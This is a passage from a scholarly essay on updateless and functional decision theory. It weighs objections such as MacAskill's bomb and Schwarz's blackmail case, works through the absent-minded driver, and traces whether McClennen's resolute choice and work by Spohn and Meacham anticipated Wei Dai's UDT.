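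The result also depends on what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the best policy is to take the left-hand box when that box is empty and the right-hand box when the left-hand one contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes the left-hand box, so the predictor leaves out the bomb. If the predictor makes a mistake, the real agent sees the bomb, pays $100 to take the right-hand box and lives. UDT agrees with MacAskill about this version, so his objection applies only if the simulated agent also believes it is facing a bomb.

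Guaranteed Payoffs rules out paying in Parfit's hitchhiker as well as taking the bomb. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is certain that paying leaves him 1,000 poorer, so a resolute hitchhiker violates the principle when he pays. So does an agent that pays Omega after seeing the coin land tails. The resolute agent in the Allais tree does not violate it, because it does not know how its gamble will turn out. In the bomb case, a resolute agent that hears of the boxes only when it faces them has no earlier plan to keep, so it pays the $100.

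*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that agents who take the left-hand box find a bomb in it in only one of a trillion trillion cases, and otherwise keep their lives and their $100. It quotes a commenter who compares the objection to judging air travel by the people whose plane crashed. The comparison supports having the policy, since boarding a plane is sensible when crashes are rare. But the agent knows about the bomb when it chooses, while passengers board without knowing that their plane will crash.

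MacAskill thinks arguments about which agents do best conflate several things one might evaluate, including acts, dispositions and rules. One can judge acts by their own results, or judge rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker takes the second approach, so on his view a right act need not have the best consequences. UDT treats policies and acts much as Hooker treats rules and acts, so it faces Parfit's objection to Gauthier.

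MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. His example is two calculators that are identical except that the second, made in a foreign country, shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and omits it whenever the first shows one. The calculators compute the same function if people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they read it as we do. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines determines whether they compute the same function, so it may be indeterminate what FDT recommends. Resolute choice avoids this difficulty, because a resolute agent needs to know only which plan it adopted.

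### A one-dollar blackmail

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection with a less violent example. In his example, someone can ruin you by revealing a secret, but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, but under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

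Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens you with ruin, which would cost you $500,000. She threatens only people she predicts will pay, and she misjudges one person in a million. A policy of refusing then costs you 50 cents on average, while a policy of paying costs about $1. Refusing is the better policy, but a refuser who does receive the threat loses $500,000 to save $1. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

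One critic disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) do better, because it depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. But this too depends on the environment, since an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent if someone punished agents for following FDT.

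Schwarz's other example concerns a person deciding whether to have a child. She knows that a child would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have been born, so FDT recommends that she have one. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, life with a child 10, and never existing 0, and that her father would have had her anyway if he did not follow FDT. Then FDT recommends having a child if the probability that he followed it is above 90%. Resoluteness gives her no reason to have the child, because she could not have made a plan before she was born.

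Schwarz suggests that changing what agents care about could also bring some of the benefits of these policies. A person too proud to give in to blackmail prefers ruin to paying, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. She needs neither resolve nor an updateless theory, because refusing is the best choice by her own values even when the threat arrives. This does not help with Newcomb's problem, where even an agent that cares about others takes both boxes if it reasons causally, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

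### The absent-minded driver

Defenders of plans can also try to show that the later self need not disagree with the plan. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver must pass one exit on the highway and leave at the next to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a frightening road, worth 0, and if he passes both he reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. His plan therefore consists of a single probability π of continuing whenever he sees an exit. Its value is

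$$V(\pi) = \pi^2 \times 1 + \pi(1-\pi) \times 4 = 4\pi - 3\pi^2$$

which is highest at π = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he sees an exit, he might believe he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5, since he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first exit and follows his plan at the second, he can expect (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he is indifferent and can follow the plan without acting against his preferences.

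This is no accident of the numbers. If he plans to continue with probability π, he believes he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + π), and continuing now is better than leaving by

$$\frac{4-6\pi}{1+\pi}$$

The numerator is the slope of *V*. At the best plan the slope is zero, so neither act looks better than the other.

The driver's agreement with the plan depends on his treating the choice at the other exit as fixed. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2024) uses the same belief of 3/5 but concludes that he will want to leave. In the paper's comparison, leaving is worth 1.6, while continuing is worth only 1 because a driver who decides to continue does so at both exits and reaches the motel. A driver who uses his updated belief and treats his decision as settling both exits therefore abandons the best plan.

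Their own solution gives a different plan. The driver considers each possible destination at each of two times, and on seeing an exit he rules out having already taken the first one. If we give the two times equal weight beforehand, a plan is then worth

$$\frac{2(4\pi - 3\pi^2)}{1+\pi}$$

which is highest at about 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that only this plan protects the driver from a series of bets that would guarantee him a loss. Judged before the trip by the original formula, it is worth about 1.28 instead of 1.33.

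They also offer a version in which the disagreement never arises. Before setting out, the driver considers whether he will be absent-minded at neither exit, one of them, or both, where being absent-minded means driving past an exit without noticing it. If he consciously sees an exit, he learns that he is not absent-minded at both. This cannot change whether he prefers to leave or continue, because both choices would have had the same result if he had been absent-minded at both exits. The theorem about best plans applies again, but only because the driver now has a different problem.

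### Beliefs that endorse the best policy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far the driver's agreement with his plan extends to problems with predictors. They start from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might itself be the predictor's simulation. If it gives this a probability of one half, a causal agent has reason to take one box. In the simulation, doing so causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, while outside the simulation it loses $1,000. On average it gains

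$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

They use a general rule, generalised thirding, which sets the probability of being in a situation in proportion to how often the agent can expect to be in it. This rule gave the driver a probability of 3/5.

Many predictors do not run simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow other parts of the world to depend on the agent's policy in almost any way. They ask whether some set of beliefs about where the agent is, and what its act affects there, would lead a causal agent to endorse the policy that is best by evidential reasoning from the start. Their main result covers cases where the dependence is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere. In these cases, an agent with the right beliefs endorses a policy exactly when no small shift toward any act would improve the policy's value from the start. The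 best policy always meets this condition, so the agent endorses it.

If the dependence is continuous but may have corners, a weaker result holds. A series of problems approximates the original more and more closely, each has a policy the agent endorses, and these policies approach the best ones. If the dependence has jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs lead the agent to endorse the best policy for every pair of prizes. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box for any agent that takes one box with probability at least 0.9. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 0.9. But an agent is willing to randomize only if both acts look equally good to it, and beliefs that make them look equally good for one pair of prizes will generally not do so for another.

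The test can also approve bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. A drug makes Theodora decide twice without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Given the example's payoffs, cooperating with probability *p* is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)² to Dorothea.

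| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Value from the start | Endorsed when she chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

She endorses the worst policy because the slope is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top. Beliefs of this kind permit her to follow the best policy, but she has to compare whole policies to identify it.

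They would also change the cases behind the first objection. If Omega simulates the agent after heads and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, an agent that hears "tails" should assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, provided that a simulated agent cares about money that only the real one would receive. An agent facing the bomb could also think it was almost certainly a simulation. This uncertainty removes the conflict, but the original cases rule it out. MacAskill stipulates that the agent is certain what its act will bring about, and Nesov's agent knows that the coin landed tails.

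### Fitting one's beliefs to the plan

Economists have tried something similar for agents that dislike unknown odds. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) look for updating rules under which such an agent still wants to carry out its plan after learning something. They credit Machina and McClennen with recognizing that the updated preferences must then depend on more than what the agent has learned.

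Their example uses the urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. The agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing and on red if yellow pays. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one with 20 red balls and one with 40, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. Ordinary updating gives the first hypothesis a weight of 5/12, or about 0.417, whatever the agent had planned. The choice between black and red is now the same whether or not yellow would have paid, so these beliefs cannot support both plans. One of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules takes the plan into account, and gives a weight of about 0.459 if the agent planned to bet on black and about 0.376 if it planned to bet on red. The average chance of black is then 50.7% in the first case and 49.3% in the second, so the agent still prefers the bet it planned either way.

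The absent-minded driver's beliefs also depend on his plan, but this is because he reaches the second exit more often if he continues more often. His beliefs do not depend on how much he values home or the motel, a condition Cooper and colleagues impose on every theory of beliefs they consider. In the urn case, the plan has no effect on the balls, and the agent's weights differ only because yellow would have paid a different amount.

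Hanany and Klibanoff defend their rules by arguing that an agent choosing a rule in advance would want one of them, because it gives the best results by the agent's preferences at that time. This is a reason to adopt the rule if the earlier preferences have authority over the later choice, but it will not persuade someone who denies that they do.

### Why should an earlier standpoint have authority?

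The philosopher Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for you to do now depends on what you believe and want now, so your earlier self has no special authority over you. DiGiovanni uses this view against updatelessness. He treats the person who thinks about a problem beforehand and the one who later chooses as two deciders who mostly share values but have different evidence. If their choices together lead to a sure loss, neither has to be irrational, because neither chose the whole sequence.

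DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can. But he thinks that merely intending something does not bind the later self, and obliges it no more than your endorsing a social norm obliges other people. He therefore expects people to overestimate their commitments. Someone who intends to take only one transparent box may find, when she sees the million, that she can still take both, and a good predictor would have foreseen that.

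The hitchhiker would buy a costly device to force himself to pay, so one might ask why he does not simply pay without it. DiGiovanni answers with an analogy in which your mother, who wants you to live as much as you do, finds you and the driver in the city, and the harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She might have agreed to this beforehand if your rescue had depended on it, but burning the money now would achieve nothing. The analogy works only if your later self is as distinct from your earlier self as your mother is from you, which defenders of resolute choice deny.

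A time-slice view still allows an agent to consider how the world depends on its decision in ways that aren't causal. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested that a time-slice version of FDT would take one box when the box is opaque, take both when it could see the million, and refuse to pay Omega after tails. Hedden's view therefore conflicts with ignoring one's evidence, but not necessarily with treating one's decision as the output of an algorithm.

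Some philosophers think the past matters to rationality in other ways. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, defends a rule connecting past beliefs directly to present ones, though he reports that most philosophers he has talked to reject any such rule. He argues that if rational beliefs depended only on present sensory input, you would have to give up most of your beliefs about your surroundings whenever you closed your eyes. This gives some support to the idea that an agent is more than a series of separate deciders. But the rule is about how an agent should revise its beliefs as it learns, so accepting it gives the agent no reason to decide by its earlier beliefs.

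MacAskill objected that judging policies by a prior leads to absurd choices. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. MacAskill said that if you judge by your prior, you should still choose avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, replied that the prior ranks policies, and the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. If you had thought it 70% likely that you would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado would give you a 70% chance of getting the sandwich you prefer, while the best policy would guarantee it. In this case, unlike the bomb case, the updateless agent chooses as an updating agent would.

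In 2026 Demski developed the defense further. A decision theorist can consider a single choice point, with the agent's beliefs and options there, and ask what to advise. Or she can consider the whole setup and compare how much different ways of deciding would earn in it on average. Demski prefers the second approach because it lets us dismiss complaints about situations an agent would never get into. By this standard UDT does best in transparent-box problems and in counterfactual mugging.

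Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice should not set them against one another. One precise version of this idea requires that no other policy be better for some of the agent's choice points and worse for none. This requirement supports paying in the Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, where a policy of refusing costs the agent more however the coin lands. It does not require paying in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because paying would leave the agent $100 worse off at the choice point after tails. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse there if it cares only about the world it is actually in, so his argument allows some agents to update.

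A resolute agent can say that the earlier plan has authority because the agent adopted it. If it also made a promise to someone else, as the hitchhiker did, it has whatever reasons promises give. An updateless agent that first hears of Omega after the toss adopted no such plan beforehand, so it can appeal only to a prior. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes such choices as cooperating with one's past self. That description fits an agent whose past self wanted its cooperation, but DiGiovanni points out that in some cases no such self existed. For example, nobody wondered whether she would exist before finding out that she did.

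### When the earlier standpoint was ignorant

Even if an earlier standpoint has authority, it may have been a bad one. This is the main worry of Martín Soto, who has written about updatelessness in superintelligent AI systems. An updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior. Soto thinks this is a poor guide to rational choice when the world is much more complicated than the agent imagined, and a worse one when other agents are trying to predict the agent.

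An updateless agent is harmed when its prior gives too much weight to a possibility in which someone rewards or punishes the agent for what it would do elsewhere. For example, suppose its prior gives a 40% chance to meeting No-mega, a being that rewards those who would refuse to pay Omega. The agent will then refuse to pay Omega. It will still refuse after learning beyond doubt that No-mega does not exist, because it does not update the 40%. Ordinary ignorance does little harm, because a policy can specify what to do after each discovery.

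A defender can reply that the prior may include the possibility that it is mistaken. If updating looks better according to the prior, an updateless agent can adopt a policy of acting as an updating agent would. Soto agrees that this helps, but he thinks any prior must leave something out, and that this will happen long before the agent knows enough to commit itself to anything forever.

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to fix this. It treats learning that a possibility is false differently from thinking of a possibility for the first time. Suppose an agent planned to pay Omega without having imagined No-mega. When it later thinks of No-mega, it estimates the probability it would have given No-mega at the start, then chooses the best policy under the revised prior. If that probability is 40%, it stops paying. But the agent does not change the prior when it sees the coin land tails,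 because it had already considered that possibility.

The two kinds of discovery are hard to distinguish in practice. An agent often thinks of a new possibility because of something it has observed, and must then estimate how likely that possibility seemed beforehand. An agent that has just lost the toss also has a motive to think of reasons not to pay. If Omega foresees that the agent will respond to tails by imagining No-mega and refusing, Omega will give the agent nothing after heads. Other agents could also exploit its open-mindedness by suggesting possibilities when it suits them.

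Michael Bratman holds that people with limited time benefit from plans only if they do not readily reconsider them, so a rational person has habits that determine when she does. In cases of temptation, he thinks she has reason to keep to her plan if, once it is over, she would regret having abandoned it and would not regret having followed it. Richard Holton focuses on resolutions, which people form to withstand desires they expect to have. He thinks it is reasonable for a person not to reconsider a resolution when the temptation it was meant to overcome arises, but reasonable to reconsider if circumstances change so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose.

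Holton's rule resembles open-minded updatelessness. An agent that resolved to pay Omega took tails into account when it made its plan, so losing the toss gives it no reason to reconsider, but discovering No-mega may. Bratman's condition gives a different answer because, whenever the agent that pays Omega after tails looks back, it will have $100 less and will have gained nothing, whereas the person who waits until day 11 for the 15 will be glad that she waited.

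## Whether resolute choice is a precursor of updateless decision theory

McClennen set out resolute choice 19 years before Dai proposed UDT. Calling resolute choice a precursor of UDT might mean only that it came first, or also that it influenced Dai or already contained his theory. The evidence for the last two claims is much weaker.

### An argument about blind spots

In 2024, Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had not adopted or reinvented any of his ideas, including UDT, and asked how big academia's blind spots were. Kollin replied that UDT had no published paper and no rigorous statement. He quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said on a podcast that she could not tell whether UDT and its relatives were real competitors to existing theories or just intriguing ideas. Kollin also said it was unclear how much UDT differed from McClennen's resolute choice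 and Meacham's cohesive decision theory.

Another commenter, Sami Petersen, wrote that academic analogues of UDT had existed since the early 1990s and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introduction to dynamic choice covers them. He suggested that academics might therefore reverse Dai's question and ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were.

Dai thought this was unfair. He replied that academics had some of the parts, but that nobody seemed to have put them together before Levinstein and Soares presented functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. They had searched the literature, and he assumed they would have told him if they had found something very similar to UDT. He was complaining that no academic seemed to think that combining updatelessness with the view of the agent as an algorithm was clearly the most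 promising direction in decision theory. When Kollin asked what was so special about that combination, Dai pointed to the problems it had seemed to solve.

Kollin did not think McClennen had already invented UDT. He called resolute choice "much more permissive" than updatelessness because it has only two requirements. The agent must rank plans as it would if it could settle everything in a single choice at the start, and it must keep the same favorite plan throughout. Neither requires the agent to maximize expected utility by its prior probabilities, so an agent like Buchak's Rhoda can meet both.

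Petersen's date is right for McClennen, whose book came out in 1990, but Meacham's paper appeared in 2010, a year after Dai's proposal. Dai also pointed out that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's paper on Newcomb's problem came out in 2012, after Dai's own post. However, Kollin noted that the journal had received it in 2008, and the paper mentions that Spohn presented a first version in April 2003. Spohn is therefore a better example than Meacham of an academic who reached similar conclusions before Dai.

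### Did McClennen influence Dai?

LessWrong's writers could easily have come across resolute choice. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points readers to *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 collection of essays. Its fourth chapter is Gauthier's "Maximization Constrained", and its fifth is McClennen's "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice". But the post recommends the book as a source on Newcomb's problem and mentions only the essay that introduced the problem, so it does not show that Yudkowsky read McClennen's chapter, let alone that Dai did.

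Dai's account of how he arrived at UDT suggests that Yudkowsky influenced him, rather than McClennen or Gauthier. He recalls first trying to devise a version that took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defected against a copy of itself, as academic causal decision theorists would. He gave this up after reading Yudkowsky's posts. If he had been working from McClennen or Gauthier, he would have known that some philosophers already defended cooperation. His memory doesn't settle the question, though, because he also thinks he had come across Meacham's and Spohn's papers before and forgotten them.

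The resemblance between the theories is not good evidence of influence either, because people who have read none of this literature can come up with the same idea. Schwarz describes teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, some of whom argued for taking only one box because committing to it would make it likely that the predictor put in the million. Many of them agreed that their reasoning also favored taking one box when both boxes are transparent, which evidential decision theory does not recommend. Schwarz thinks it is uncontroversial that you should commit to one box before the prediction if you can, but the students applied the same reasoning to a choice made afterward.

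Resolute choice and UDT share some sources. Both literatures discuss Newcomb's problem, and Gauthier and Yudkowsky both wrote about people in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. A later LessWrong post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, made the connection with Gauthier explicit. It attributed to him the view that one should ask which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff, not which decision would have the best outcome at the time, and presented Parfit's objections. Dai had proposed UDT by then, however.

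### Predictors before updateless decision theory

McClennen's 1985 chapter applied resolute choice to the prisoner's dilemma. On the usual view, two players who agree to cooperate will both defect unless someone enforces the agreement. McClennen concluded that resolute players who know enough about each other can keep the agreement and avoid spending resources on enforcement. Each player cooperates only if they expect the other to, so each is in effect responding to a forecast of the other's choice.

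In his chapter, Gauthier examined how accurate such forecasts need to be. He compared "constrained maximizers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, with "straightforward maximizers", who always defect. His agents are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions with some but not perfect reliability.

We can work through his comparison with the payoffs used earlier: 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer deceives a constrained one with probability *q*. The average payoffs are then

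$$V(\text{constrained}) = 1 + rp - (1-r)q$$

$$V(\text{straightforward}) = 1 + 2rq$$

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, constrained maximizers average 1.35 and straightforward maximizers average 1.10. If *p* falls to 0.6 and *q* rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.10 and 1.40, so straightforward maximizers do better. Gauthier concluded that being a constrained maximizer is rational when people can read one another well enough, and that acting on the disposition is then rational too.

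The same formulas reproduce Dai's problem, in which most of the population uses UDT and nobody can identify the few causal agents. Setting *r* to 0.9 and both *p* and *q* to 1 gives 1.8 for the cooperators and 2.8 for the defectors. Gauthier would say that the cooperators lack the information that makes constraint rational. A UDT agent may still cooperate, because it thinks of all the UDT agents as making one decision together. Gauthier gave no such argument, and his agents benefit from their dispositions because other people detect those dispositions, which is an ordinary causal effect.

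Gauthier defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem in a 1989 essay. This fits his general view of deliberation, since agents who deliberate in a way that leads them to take one box usually get the million.

Kavka reached a very different conclusion about his toxin puzzle, which he published in 1983. The puzzle grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend a retaliation that it would later have no reason to carry out. Suppose the donor's million is worth 100 to you and a day of illness −10. The four combinations of intention and act have these values:

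| | You intend to drink | You do not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | 90 | −10 |
| You do not drink | 100 | 0 |

Kavka argued that a rational person knows he will have no reason to drink once the donor has checked his intention, and so cannot intend to drink. That rules out the whole left-hand column, and the best remaining combination is worth 0. Gauthier ruled out only the combination worth 100, so the best remaining one is to intend to drink and then drink, which is worth 90.

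### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012) argued in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that even a causal decision theorist should drink the toxin and take one box. In his version of the toxin puzzle, a scientist scans your brain at midnight and pays you $10,000 if you intend to drink the toxin at noon the next day.

In the usual causal diagram of this case, drinking has no effect on the earlier scan, so a causal agent should not drink. Spohn adds a separate node for the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. If you decide only at noon, the decision affects only whether you drink. But if you decide before midnight, it causes both the scan result and the drinking.

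You should then compare the effects of each possible decision. Suppose a few hours of illness are as bad for you as losing $1,000, and the scanner is right with probability *p*. Deciding to drink is worth 10,000*p* − 1,000, and deciding not to drink is worth 10,000(1 − *p*), so you should decide to drink if *p* is above 0.55.

Spohn compares the toxin puzzle with two stories about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who already has the desire gains nothing by abstaining. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by a route other than smoking. A rational person who knows this should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Spohn thinks the toxin puzzle is like the second story because the decision, like the desire, has important effects besides the act.

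The decision point can also be removed from the diagram. The simpler diagram includes an arrow from drinking at noon to the earlier scan at midnight. This arrow represents only their common cause, your decision, though it looks like backward causation. Drinking is again the act with the highest conditional expected utility.

Spohn's account requires you to follow through at noon, when drinking will do you no good. On his view, someone who has decided intends to stand by the decision and refuses to reconsider it, so someone who expects to decide again later has not decided yet. One LessWrong reader objected that people cannot make decisions in advance in this sense, because at noon you can still ask whether to drink, and your earlier resolution is only a suggestion. DiGiovanni raises the same objection to resolute choice.

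Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because people usually imagine hearing about it only after the predictor has filled the boxes. He answers that you may have been committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to you. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you may have held for years without considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

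This earlier commitment is real, but the agent did not deliberately make it. Applying his account to counterfactual mugging, which he does not discuss, shows how much depends on this commitment. An agent that first decides after seeing tails would refuse to pay, since its decision could no longer bring it any reward. It would pay only if it had already been committed to paying before the toss, even though it had never heard of Omega. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, even that commitment would not help, since it would come too late to cause the forecast.

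Unlike Dai, Spohn connects his work to McClennen's. His method starts from the agent's last decision and works backward, as sophisticated choice does. But it also lets the agent settle several future acts at once, and he says it therefore contains elements of resolute choice. He thinks nobody, including himself, has a complete rule for choosing over time.

Spohn had earlier extended the approach to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, in his work on what he calls dependency equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given how likely the other is to act in each way if they themselves cooperate or defect. With the payoffs above, suppose each player expects the other to make the same choice with probability *m*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*m* and defecting has one of 3 − 2*m*, so cooperating is better if *m* is above 0.75. One LessWrong reader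 was astounded never to have heard of Spohn, who seemed to them to have had most of the insights behind functional decision theory years before the forum existed.

### Who had which part

The table compares these authors with others whose work had some elements of UDT. Dai recalled that a 1997 paper on the absent-minded driver, which he had cited, contained an idea similar to updatelessness, though its authors did not like it. The table also includes Gerard Rothfus, a philosopher who more recently proposed a causal decision theory based on plans.

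| Author | Judges from before the observations | Judges whole policies | Uses a standpoint nobody occupied | Treats the agent as an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClennen (1990) | If the agent planned then | Yes | No | No |
| Gauthier, on agents others can read | If the agent committed itself then | Yes, as dispositions | No | No |
| 1997 papers on the absent-minded driver | Yes, before the drive | Yes | No | No |
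| Dai (2009) | Yes | Only from 2010 | Yes | Yes |
| Meacham (2010) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spohn | If the agent had decided by then | Can settle several acts at once | No, but the decision may be one the agent never noticed making | No |
| Rothfus | If the agent planned then | Yes | No | No |
| Levinstein and Soares (2020) | Yes, if we classify functional decision theory as updateless | One output at a time | Yes | Yes |

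The comparison supports Dai's claim that he combined parts that academics had kept separate. Meacham's theory came closest to the version that Dai corrected in 2010, and lacked only the view of the agent as an algorithm. Kollin suggested that combining Meacham's theory with Spohn's version of causal decision theory could produce something very like functional decision theory. Dai replied that he had skimmed Spohn's paper and had not found the algorithmic view in it. Spohn holds that the decision matters because it causes the prediction, but Dai thinks a decision can matter without causing anything.

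McClennen's row depends on how one reads him. According to Kollin, McClennen's book is sometimes unclear about whether resoluteness is an ability to make internal commitments or a way of letting the wider decision tree affect a choice. The two readings can lead to different choices when an agent first hears of Omega's offer after the coin has landed tails. An agent that relies on commitments has made none about the offer, so it refuses. But an agent that judges each choice by its place in the whole tree could work out that, before the toss, the best plan was to pay on tails, and so it could pay.

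McClennen later described his book as being about plans that agents have deliberately adopted, which favors the first reading. The second reading would make his view much closer to Meacham's, but it would still fall short of UDT, since an agent can consider the whole tree and still defect against an exact copy of itself.
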